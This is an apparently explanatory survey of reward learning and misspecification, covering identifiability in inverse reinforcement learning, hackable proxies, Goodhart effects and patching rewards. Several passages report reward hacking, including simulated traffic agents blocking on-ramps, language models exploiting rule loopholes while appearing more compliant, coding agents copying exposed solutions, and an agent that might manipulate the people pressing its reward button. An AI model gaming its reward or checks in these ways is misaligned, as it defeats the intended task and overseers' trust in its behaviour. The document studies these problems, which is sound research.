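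Shaping can make a reward favour a different policy when the discount factor changes. Suppose an agent can go from $s_0$ directly to $s_2$ or by way of $s_1$. Add $\gamma_1X$ to the reward for entering $s_1$ and subtract $X$ from the reward for leaving it. With discount factor $\gamma_1$ these cancel, because this is potential shaping with a potential of $X$ at $s_1$. With $\gamma_2$ the detour's value changes by $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)X$. If $X$ is 100 and the discount factor goes from 0.9 to 0.95, the detour loses 5, which is enough to make it worse than the direct route if it was previously better by 4. This can happen in every environment except those where actions don't affect where the agent goes. If a single transition carries all the reward, however, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

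Changing the starting state does less harm than changing the dynamics. The best action in a state doesn't depend on where the episode began, so a reward that gives the right best policies from every state still does so when the starting state changes. This requires the data to cover every state, and Skalse and Abate assume that all states are reachable in training. If no expert went near the back door, the learnt reward there could be anything.

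Skalse and Abate also showed that two rewards can rank policies the same way under all dynamics even if they differ by more than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant. Their example has two states and rewards only one action in one of them. The first reward gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to the other, and the second gives 0.5 and 1. Under any dynamics, that action has a positive expected reward and every other action has an expected reward of zero, so both rewards rank policies by how often they take that action, with discounting. But no combination of shaping and scaling turns one reward into the other. This doesn't conflict with the theorem from Ng and colleagues, which concerns terms that are safe to add to every base reward. The example is of little use to a designer because it depends on the reward being zero almost everywhere. Skalse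 and Abate did not determine the full set of rewards that rank policies the same way under all dynamics.

### Rewards that ignore the next state

Theorem 4.2 needs a reward that can tell next states apart. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, S'-redistribution has nothing to move, and the 11 and −9 are ruled out. What remains is a form of shaping:

$$R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T_1(s,a)}[\Phi(S')]-\Phi(s).$$

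Ordinary potential shaping uses the potential of the state the agent actually reaches, so it adjusts to new dynamics. Here the reward for each action instead includes the next state's potential averaged over the training dynamics, and that average stays the same when the dynamics change.

Suppose an algorithm learns the robot's true utility plus shaping of this kind, with a potential of 20 in the first corridor on the right and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, turning right adds 20 and leaving that corridor subtracts 20, so the right-hand route still totals 5. Now the hospital swaps the two routes, so that turning right leads to the short one through the ward. The true returns are now 1 for right and 5 for left. But the learnt reward still adds 20 for turning right, and the penalty of 20 for leaving the corridor now falls on the left-hand route. The totals are 21 for right and −15 for left,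 so the robot drives through the ward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated how much room this leaves. Their expert maximises its return plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are, so it takes every action with some probability. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The expert's action probabilities supply only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because they sum to one in each state. That leaves one free number per state, $v(s)$, and every reward consistent with the expert's policy $\pi$ has the form

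$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}[v(S')].$$

Any choice of $v$ is consistent with the expert's behaviour, and it becomes the value the expert places on each state. Observing the expert shows which actions it prefers, but not how much of that preference comes from the reward for the action itself and how much from the value of the states the action leads to.

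### Rewards built to produce a chosen policy

The formula can also be used for policy teaching, where a designer constructs a reward that makes a target policy optimal. If the target policy gives every action a nonzero probability, the designer can insert it as $\pi$ and choose any $v$. An agent with the same preference for randomness will learn exactly that policy from the resulting reward.

The guarantee in other environments depends on $v$. If $v$ is zero, the reward is just $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For example, if $\lambda$ is 1 and the target policy turns right at the entrance with probability 0.99, the robot gets about −0.01 for turning right and −4.6 for turning left. This reward doesn't depend on the dynamics or the discount factor, so the target policy is optimal in every environment with the same states and actions. In the building with the relocated ward, the robot will still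 turn right 99 times in 100.

With any other $v$ that varies between states, the reward generally contains an average over the training dynamics, so the guarantee holds only in the training environment. In other environments, the best policy under this reward depends on $v$, which the designer may have picked for convenience. In either case, the designer uses the true utility only to decide which policy to teach, so a high true return is assured only where that policy is still good.

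The bonus of 4 for turning right is a crude form of policy teaching.

### Watching experts in several environments

An expert that turns right may like right turns or may like what lies to the right. Watching it in a building where the right turn leads somewhere else can show which. Cao and colleagues proved that the behaviour of two experts with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors determines that reward up to an added constant.

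Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a test that a computer can run. Write the formula above once for each expert. Both must give the same reward, so for every state and action

$$v_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_{T_1}[v_1(S')]-v_2(s)+\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_{T_2}[v_2(S')]=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)}.$$

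The equations are linear in the $2n$ unknown values of $v_1$ and $v_2$, and their right-hand side is observable. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank $2n-1$. The rank cannot reach $2n$ because no expert's behaviour determines the constant.

In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 35 every time, as the test requires. They also recovered the reward on a 100-state grid from two experts whose moves went astray at different rates, and from two who differed only in their discount factors. Real observers must estimate the dynamics, and small errors can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues derived a margin by which the estimated matrix must pass the test.

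The leftover constant can change which policy scores highest. It makes no difference if every policy collects it for equally long, as in the endless episodes these theorems assume. But the robot's episodes end on delivery, so a longer route collects it more times. In the building with the relocated ward, an extra 5 per step would raise the three-step left route from 7 to 22 and the five-step right route from −1 to 24.

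Some rewards can't be recovered from experts' behaviour, however many experts there are. Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens whenever part of the state changes by itself, unaffected by the agent's actions or the rest of the state. For example, a reward could include an extra 50 for every sunny day. Since the robot can't affect the weather, all policies would gain equally and no expert's behaviour would reveal the bonus. For the same reason, the bonus does no harm unless a robot can influence the weather.

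A designer who only wants good behaviour in one new environment therefore does not need to identify the full reward. Observing two experts is enough if observing a third in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further, and Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this too. They tried it on a grid where wind pushes the agent around and changes direction on its own. Observing four experts under different winds did not identify the reward, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new wind pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, experts facing productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict the behaviour of an expert facing shocks of 0.6. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales, they could identify it exactly.

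All this assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. If it also depends on the next state, an action's expected reward changes with the dynamics, and the two experts no longer share an $R(s,a)$ to identify. More environments can help here as well. Say an action leads to either A or B, and an observer somehow knew that its expected reward was 1 both when A had a probability of 0.5 and when it had a probability of 0.9. Then the reward would have to be 1 for each outcome. But an action with $m$ possible next states needs at least $m$ such environments, and it is hard to collect demonstrations from that many.

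The observer must also know the dynamics of each expert's environment and the expert's discount factor, which people don't usually state. Skalse and Abate showed that if the algorithm assumes the wrong dynamics or discount factor, the usual models of expert behaviour cannot guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies.

### Rewards that depend on the state alone

When only one environment is available, a designer can restrict the form of the reward instead. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) call a learnt reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same best policy as the true reward under all of them. They argue that if the true reward depends only on the current state, and the algorithm learns a reward of the same form that explains the expert's behaviour in one suitable environment, the learnt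 reward is disentangled for all dynamics. The robot's true utility meets the first condition because delivery, the ward and the step penalty can all be read off the state, whereas the bonus for turning right depends on the robot's action.

Their method trains two models against each other. One is a policy that tries to behave like the expert. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert rather than the policy:

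$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The policy's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f-\log\pi$, so $f$ acts as the reward and $-\log\pi$ encourages randomness. The function $h$ is meant to absorb any shaping. After training, the designer discards $h$ and trains a new policy on $g$ in the new environment. When the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ converges to the true reward plus a constant and $h$ to the expert's value function plus a constant.

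Without this split, a discriminator that scores single steps converges to $f=\log\pi^{*}(a\mid s)$, where $\pi^{*}$ is the expert's policy. This is the policy-teaching reward with $v=0$ and $\lambda=1$. Fu and colleagues found several cases in which this reward led the new agent to copy the expert's old actions after the environment had changed.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and optimising it in another with significantly different dynamics. Rewards that depended only on the state led to optimal or near-optimal behaviour, while methods that did not account for reward shaping failed. On tasks without transfer, the paper's method did about as well as generative adversarial imitation learning, an established method that leaves no reward to reuse because its discriminator ends up outputting 0.5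 for everything. Good performance in the original environment therefore did not show that a method had learnt anything that would transfer. The experts were agents trained on a known reward, which suits the algorithm's assumptions better than human demonstrators would.

Cao and colleagues pointed out that Fu and colleagues had not said precisely what actions must be available, and that on some readings their conditions are too weak. For example, in an environment with only one action, watching an expert reveals nothing about the reward. The corrected result covers environments where the dynamics are deterministic, or where each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states. In these environments, watching one expert is enough to identify a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked directly if the agent could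 reach either of them in one step from the same state, and indirectly if a chain of such pairs connects them.

A robot that strictly alternates between loading and driving fails this condition. Adding $c$ to the reward of every loading state and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from that of every driving state does not change its behaviour, because each gain is cancelled by the discounted loss in the next state. If a new environment let the robot load twice in a row, the gains and losses would no longer always cancel, and the modified reward could change its behaviour.

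Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that only a state-only reward can be disentangled for all dynamics. Taken literally, this is too strong, because potential shaping depends on the next state and still preserves the best policies under any dynamics. Their own example of shaping that fails when the dynamics change attaches the potential to the action, like the 20 for turning right.

A more practical limitation is that the true reward may depend on actions. If the hospital objects to hard braking as well as to driving through wards, a state-only reward cannot express that directly, and the algorithm will have to attribute the expert's gentle driving to something about the places where it slows down. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, a 2022 paper on learning rewards that transfer across dynamics, notes that both this method and a later one called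 f-IRL assume a state-only true reward. Whether that assumption holds depends on what the hospital wants, and demonstrations from a single building may fit the assumption even when it is false.

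## How much true utility can optimising a proxy lose?

Training changes the situations an agent meets even when the environment stays the same. A designer usually checks a proxy against familiar behaviour, but the learning algorithm then searches for higher-scoring behaviour, which may be unlike anything the designer checked. In traffic control, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) confirmed that higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes under a policy modelled on human drivers. They then trained a policy to maximise average speed in a simulator. Its cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while everyone behind them waited. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their behaviour could not have exposed this flaw in the proxy.

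A better optimiser is more likely to find behaviour that scores well on the proxy but poorly on true utility. The reward and the environment determine the error in the objective, but a poorly trained agent may never encounter that error, and so can earn more true utility than one that maximises the proxy perfectly.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Ideally, raising the proxy return would never lower the true return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy $\tilde R$ hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

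$$V^{R}(\pi)<V^{R}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad V^{\tilde R}(\pi)>V^{\tilde R}(\pi'),$$

and unhackable if there are none. Ties don't count against a proxy.

Their example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks fewer clean rooms above more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It is hackable if the third room is worth 3, because it ranks the first two rooms together above the third, although their combined value is only 2.5.

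The analysis so far assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, it could clean the attic half the time. The proxy that omits the kitchen gives this policy a return of 0.5 and always cleaning the kitchen a return of 0, but their true returns are 0.5 and 1. The proxy that looked safe is therefore hackable, because it ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment. Unless the true reward gives every policy the same return, a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of its visit counts, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The visit counts of all stochastic policies fill a solid region, and each return increases most steeply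 in a single direction across it. Unless the two directions are the same or one return is constant, some small step within the region raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies at the two ends of that step make the proxy hackable.

Considering only policies that score within some margin of the best proxy return, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem, because both sets still contain a solid piece of the region. Finite sets, including the set of all deterministic policies, do avoid it. If at least two policies in a finite set have different visit counts, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor flat. Such a proxy can be found by gradually rotating the reward. Before the rotation reverses the order of any two policies, it must reach a point where two policies that had different returns now have equal returns, and the reward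 at that point is the proxy. Some infinite sets also avoid the problem, such as a single policy together with all the mixtures of two others, depending on where they lie.

Often, though, a designer can merge only a few policies. In an environment with two states and two actions, the four deterministic policies can be strictly ordered in 24 ways. Reward functions can produce 12 of these orderings, and in each one a designer can merge exactly one pair of policies before the reward becomes flat.

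Unhackability is also specific to an environment. Two rewards that differ by S'-redistribution are equivalent under the training dynamics but can rank policies very differently under other dynamics. However, a hackable proxy may not lead to any hacking, because the definition counts every misordered pair of policies, including pairs that no learning algorithm would reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change that its reward doesn't account for.

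### Why further optimisation can hurt

The popular form of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy often raises the true return at first and then lowers it.

Suppose the delivery robot's policy is described by two numbers between 0 and 1: $x$, the fraction of its shift it spends delivering, and $y$, how recklessly it drives. The proxy is $2x+y$ and the true utility is $x-y/2$. Starting from $(0,0)$, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase $x$ twice as fast as $y$. This takes the robot to $(1,\,0.5)$, where the proxy is 2.5 and the true utility is 0.75. Since $x$ cannot increase further, the robot can then raise the proxy only by driving more recklessly. At $(1,1)$ the proxy has risen to 3 and the true utility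 has fallen to 0.5.

The same thing happens with visit counts, which have many more dimensions. Away from the edges of the region, an optimiser can follow the proxy's slope, and this raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two slopes is less than 90 degrees. At each edge it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

If the designer knows that the angle is at most $\theta$, they can stop safely once the proxy return gained per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the steepest rate possible anywhere. In the example, $\sin\theta$ is 0.8 and the steepest rate is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, so the threshold is about 1.79. The first leg gains 2.24 per unit and the second gains 1, so the robot stops after the first leg, at $(1,\,0.5)$. This is the best point on its path, although $(1,0)$ would have been better still.

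Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds, randomly generated environments and decision trees, using proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one in varying proportions. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on the mix of proxies tested, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as the return on any reward within the angle could start to fall, even though the true return usually wouldn't fall at that point. In the random environments the average loss was about 10% but the median was about 0.1%, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the loss.

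The rule requires an upper limit on the angle, and its guarantee no longer holds if the designer's estimate is too low. The angle also depends on the dynamics, which determine the shape of the region, so an angle measured in one building may not be correct for another.

### Leaving out something that matters

The size of the loss depends on what the proxy omits and how much of that the agent can give up to score higher on the proxy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, each of which increases a person's utility. Limited resources prevent the attributes from all increasing together, and the agent's proxy rewards only some of them.

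Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, so utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can sum to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If the system continues, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and utility drops to about 14.1, less than at the start.

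The early gain occurs because the same resources initially add more utility when used to increase revenue than when used to increase well-being. Revenue is scarce at first, and each attribute takes more resources to increase as its level rises. The advantage disappears when all four attributes are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved more generally that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest return on resources, and the agent wastes no resources, small improvements in the proxy improve the true utility.

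In this example the loss is limited, because pushing diversity below zero would free no resources. Their main theorem concerns unlimited losses. It covers any proxy that omits at least one attribute, and holds exactly when too large a change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Optimisation then leaves utility below any given level, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

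Neither condition always holds. If two attributes are worth the same and always trade one for one, reducing the omitted one to increase the other leaves true utility unchanged, however long the agent continues. If the agent can keep the omitted attributes fixed, every gain in a suitably designed proxy is also a gain in true utility.

### Low error on the training data

A learned reward can have a small average error and still lead to large regret. Suppose a reward model is right except in one state, where its score is 100 too high. If the data-collecting policy visits that state once in 10,000 steps, the average error on its data is 0.01. For a policy that spends all its time in that state, the average error is 100. More data from the data-collecting policy would hardly help, since only one example in 10,000 would come from that state.

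Judging a reward model by the agent trained alongside it can hide this problem. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues reused learned rewards to train new policies from scratch in small tabular environments and simulated control tasks, and in some cases the new policies failed. One likely reason is that a new policy visits different states, including some that raters never saw during the first run.

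Laidlaw and colleagues derived a bound that takes into account how far the new policy has moved. Let $\pi_0$ be a reference policy, such as human driving, and let $\mu_0(s,a)$ and $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted shares of time that $\pi_0$ and a new policy $\pi$ spend on each action in each state. The proxy has correlation $r>0$ with the true reward over the situations that $\pi_0$ visits, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards there. Write $J$ for the average reward per step. If $\pi$ never does anything that $\pi_0$ never does, then

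$$\frac{J^{R}(\pi)-J^{R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J^{\tilde R}(\pi)-J^{\tilde R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1.$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ is zero when the two policies behave identically, and becomes large when $\pi$ often does something that $\pi_0$ rarely did.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under $\pi_0$. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain then has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of that part can change by at most the square root in the formula when the agent moves from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$.

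Suppose a robot chooses a route once, and each of the two rewards is either 1 or −1. The table shows the share of each type of route under the reference policy and two new policies.

| Proxy | True reward | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards agree 90% of the time under the reference policy, so $r=0.8$ and $\sqrt{1-r^2}=0.6$. Both new policies raise the average proxy reward from 0 to 1, so optimising the proxy alone favours neither. For policy A, $\chi^2$ is $0.81/0.45+0.01/0.05-1=1$, and the bound guarantees an improvement of at least $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$. The actual improvement is 0.8. For policy B, $\chi^2$ is 19 and the bound is about −2.0, which guarantees nothing useful. Policy B's true reward is −1.

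The bound suggests subtracting a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy return during training, which here would select policy A. Whenever the bound's right-hand side is positive, the new policy is better than the reference policy. But in some environments the right-hand side is never positive, even though some policy improves on the reference under both rewards. The correlation and the visit shares are specific to one environment, so the designer would have to recheck them after the dynamics change.

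### More capable agents and sudden drops

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested how the loss of true utility depends on an agent's ability. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four environments: the traffic simulator, a model of an epidemic, a simulated diabetes patient and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained policies whose networks varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those cases, it fell abruptly at a certain network size, and the agents' behaviour visibly changed at the same point.

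When the proxy was average speed, smaller networks learnt to merge cars onto the highway with little disruption, but larger ones learnt to stop cars from merging at all. Nobody could have predicted this from the smaller networks' results. In the epidemic model, where the proxy ignored political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but would have been unpopular.

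Increasing ability in ways other than enlarging the network could also reduce the true reward. Longer training on *Riverraid* eventually reduced it, as did finer control of the cars' acceleration, and more testing for infection reduced it slightly. But when the proxy rewarded a plane in *Riverraid* for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the real game.

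Laidlaw and colleagues later trained new policies in three of these environments. In the diabetes simulator, Pan and colleagues had used the patient's health as the proxy and left out the cost of insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues instead made health the true reward and used a proxy that emphasised cost. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty | Trained on true reward |
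|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone did far worse than keeping the reference policy, so these runs reproduce the large losses. They didn't vary network size, so they don't test whether the losses appear suddenly as networks grow. Adding the penalty prevented the collapse in every environment. In traffic and glucose, it achieved more than four fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic model it achieved only about a ninth, presumably because the best policies were too unlike the reference. These figures slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice, because each uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer couldn't normally measure.

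Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the action probabilities instead. In the epidemic and glucose simulations, this penalty brought almost no improvement over the reference policy. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy stays close to it at every step, but after many steps the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

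People often reward progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly this can go in an environment with three states. An agent starts in a common state worth 0, which takes a long time to leave. It then reaches an instrumental state worth −1, where it can stay as long as it likes or move on to a terminal goal worth a large amount $M$. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

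Suppose $M$ is 20 and the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns a true reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. Suppose the designer then gives the instrumental state a proxy reward of 0.2, which is 1% of the reward for the goal. Under this proxy, the cycle earns $20.2/102\approx0.198$ per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 0.2 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays in the instrumental state for ever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

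The outcome depends on the dynamics. If the agent could leave the common state in one step, the cycle would earn more than 6 per step under either reward, and the agent would stay in the instrumental state only if that state's reward were above 10. A designer who tested the reward in that environment would see excellent behaviour, but the same reward would produce the worst behaviour once the way back became slow. Marklund and colleagues say the danger is greatest when the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often but can stay in, or keep returning to, states that merely lead to them.

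Potential shaping also rewards an agent for reaching a promising state, but gives no extra reward for staying there. The mistake here is to add the expected future reward again at every step. Standard reward learning can introduce this mistake unintentionally when raters compare single steps and prefer the one that leads to a better future, but the algorithm treats their preferences as judgements of immediate reward alone. Marklund and colleagues proved that in this case, with enough comparisons, the learned reward for each state equals its long-run value plus a constant. In an earlier experiment they describe, an agent trained on a learned reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

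### When a modest error is safe

Several of the worst results occur only when the proxy is enormously wrong somewhere. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study when this matters for language models. Developers commonly train these models on a learned reward minus a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. The proxy is the true utility plus an error, and the result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

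Suppose the original model gives an answer whose proxy reward has an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, a heavy-tailed distribution in which extreme errors are not very rare. A new policy that gives such answers with probability $10/t$ raises the average proxy reward by at least about 10. Its KL divergence from the original model is roughly $(10/t)\log(10t)$, which is 0.09 when $t$ is 1,000 and approaches zero as $t$ grows. The policy can therefore gain this much proxy reward while its answers are nearly always the same as before. If the original probability is $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 however large $t$ is.

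When the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and the true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the expected true utility grow without limit. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have high proxy reward but don't improve true utility. Training may not find these policies, though, and capping the reward would rule them out.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched directly for text that the larger model would score highly. A model that produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a divergence of about 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but real errors probably aren't independent of quality, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

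There is a simpler guarantee when the error is small everywhere, including in states that never came up in training. Let $e(\pi)$ be the proxy return of a policy minus its true return. If $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy under the proxy and $\pi^*$ the best under the true utility, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}^{R}(\tilde\pi)\le e(\tilde\pi)-e(\pi^*),$$

because $\tilde\pi$ has at least as high a proxy return as $\pi^*$, and can only have a lower true return if the proxy overrates it by more. If the reward is never wrong by more than $\varphi$ per step and episodes last at most $H$ steps, the regret is at most $2H\varphi$. With an error of 0.1 and five steps, that is 1. In the delivery robot's first building the true returns are 5 and 1, so taking the wrong route would cost 4, and a robot that maximises such a proxy must take the right one.

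This bound doesn't depend on the dynamics, so it also holds in new buildings. The proxy that leaves out the ward penalty overrates a route by 6 for each ward it crosses. As long as no route crosses more than one ward, the omission can lose at most 6 in true utility per delivery, wherever the ward is. Adding the bonus of 4 for turning right raises the limit to 10, and the actual loss when the ward was relocated was 8. In a building where a route crosses three wards, the limit without the bonus would rise to 18, although the proxy's error per ward would be unchanged.

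## Can a reward be repaired by patching failures one at a time?

When a trained agent misbehaves, designers often edit the reward to remove the incentive they have noticed, then retrain the agent and check its behaviour. The delivery robot's bonus for turning right was such a patch, and it failed when the ward moved. A patch can also fail in the original environment, because retraining starts a new search for high-scoring behaviour.

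### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a robot's reward rises with its speed, and anything above 2 metres per second endangers people. The robot drives at 5. A designer sees this and adds a heavy penalty for speeds above 4. After retraining, the robot drives at 4, because reward still rises with speed up to that point.

Patching a reward one failure at a time runs into what AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. If an objective gives its highest score to a plan people dislike, they may penalise that plan and any others they think resemble it. But the features that made the plan score well still add as much to the score, and similar plans usually share them. A strong optimiser therefore tends to choose the most similar plan that the penalty misses, which may be just as harmful. For example, if an AI system meant to make people happy plans to give them heroin,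 banning heroin leaves another drug with much the same effect as the next-best plan. The ban may seem to work until the system becomes more capable or gains new options.

The argument against patching requires a rich set of options. If speed is all that matters, lowering the limit to 2 solves the problem. In noughts and crosses, a program barred from the centre cannot find an equivalent square, as anyone can confirm by checking all nine. The argument also requires that the underlying objective is still wrong. A chess program with a correct definition of checkmate may play badly, but better search improves its play, so nobody has to ban bad moves one by one. Finally, the agent must choose plans for their effect on the score, because an agent that repeats a fixed routine won't look for a substitute.

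In an early example, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones. From 1982 the organisers slowed these swaps. Lenat reported that the new rules created more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile.

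*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models that searched for loopholes in simulated rules, such as those on pharmaceutical patents and credit cards. The researchers patched loopholes as the models found them. In five environments, they extended training from 10 rounds to 100. Scores mostly peaked early, but the models kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many patches addressed the wording and not the mechanism, so later answers often used the same exploit but looked more compliant.

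Some leaks are easier to close. Coding agents sometimes earn their reward by finding a published fix for the bug they are supposed to repair. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which agents exploited exposed solutions in 12% of their attempts on one set of tasks, and in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers removed the known copies from places such as version histories and package caches, and protected the test files. This removes the option instead of penalising it, and a machine has a limited number of places where a solution can be. Even so, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another model, describes auditing agents throughout training to check the known routes and search for new ones.

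### Learning what the patches have in common

A cleaning robot might break a white vase, then a blue one after its designer penalises breaking white vases, then a red one after another patch. One reply to the argument above is that the robot could treat the patches as examples and infer that it shouldn't break any vases. With enough varied patches, it might even learn restrictions that nobody had thought to write down.

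Whether patching works depends partly on which rule is simplest. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of vase colours, so a learner that favours simple rules would probably find it. But the simplest rule can be the wrong one, as when people deliver the reward by pressing a button. "Get the button pressed" then explains every reward more simply than any account of what those people wanted, and an agent that learnt this rule might manipulate them.

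*MiMo-V2.6* used a similar approach, combined with audits and changes to the environments. It collected cases in which the model cheated, had the model reflect on the faulty reasoning and rewrite that step, and added the results to the model's training data.

Learning from corrections is also guaranteed to succeed eventually in one theoretical setting. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent performs a series of tasks for the same person. Whenever its policy is worse than the person's would have been, the person corrects it by demonstrating the best policy. The paper proves an upper limit on the total number of corrections, whatever the tasks are.

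A reward with one unknown weight between 0 and 16 shows how the number of surprises can be limited. The agent acts as if the weight were at the midpoint of the remaining range. Each surprise shows which side of the midpoint the true weight is on, which at least halves the range, so four surprises are enough to narrow it to a width of 1. This works because every correction is evidence about the same unchanging reward, which has a form the agent can represent. In ordinary training on a patched reward, the agent is trained with the added penalty but doesn't treat the decision to add it as evidence about the intended reward.

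### Preference-Based Reward Repair

The strongest evidence that repair can work comes from an automated version of this cycle. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and add a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g_t(s,a,s').$$

The correction is a neural network, and the first round uses the proxy unchanged. Every proxy has a correction that turns it into the true reward, so the choice of proxy doesn't limit which rewards can be represented. The hope is that the correction is simpler than the whole reward and takes fewer human judgements to learn.

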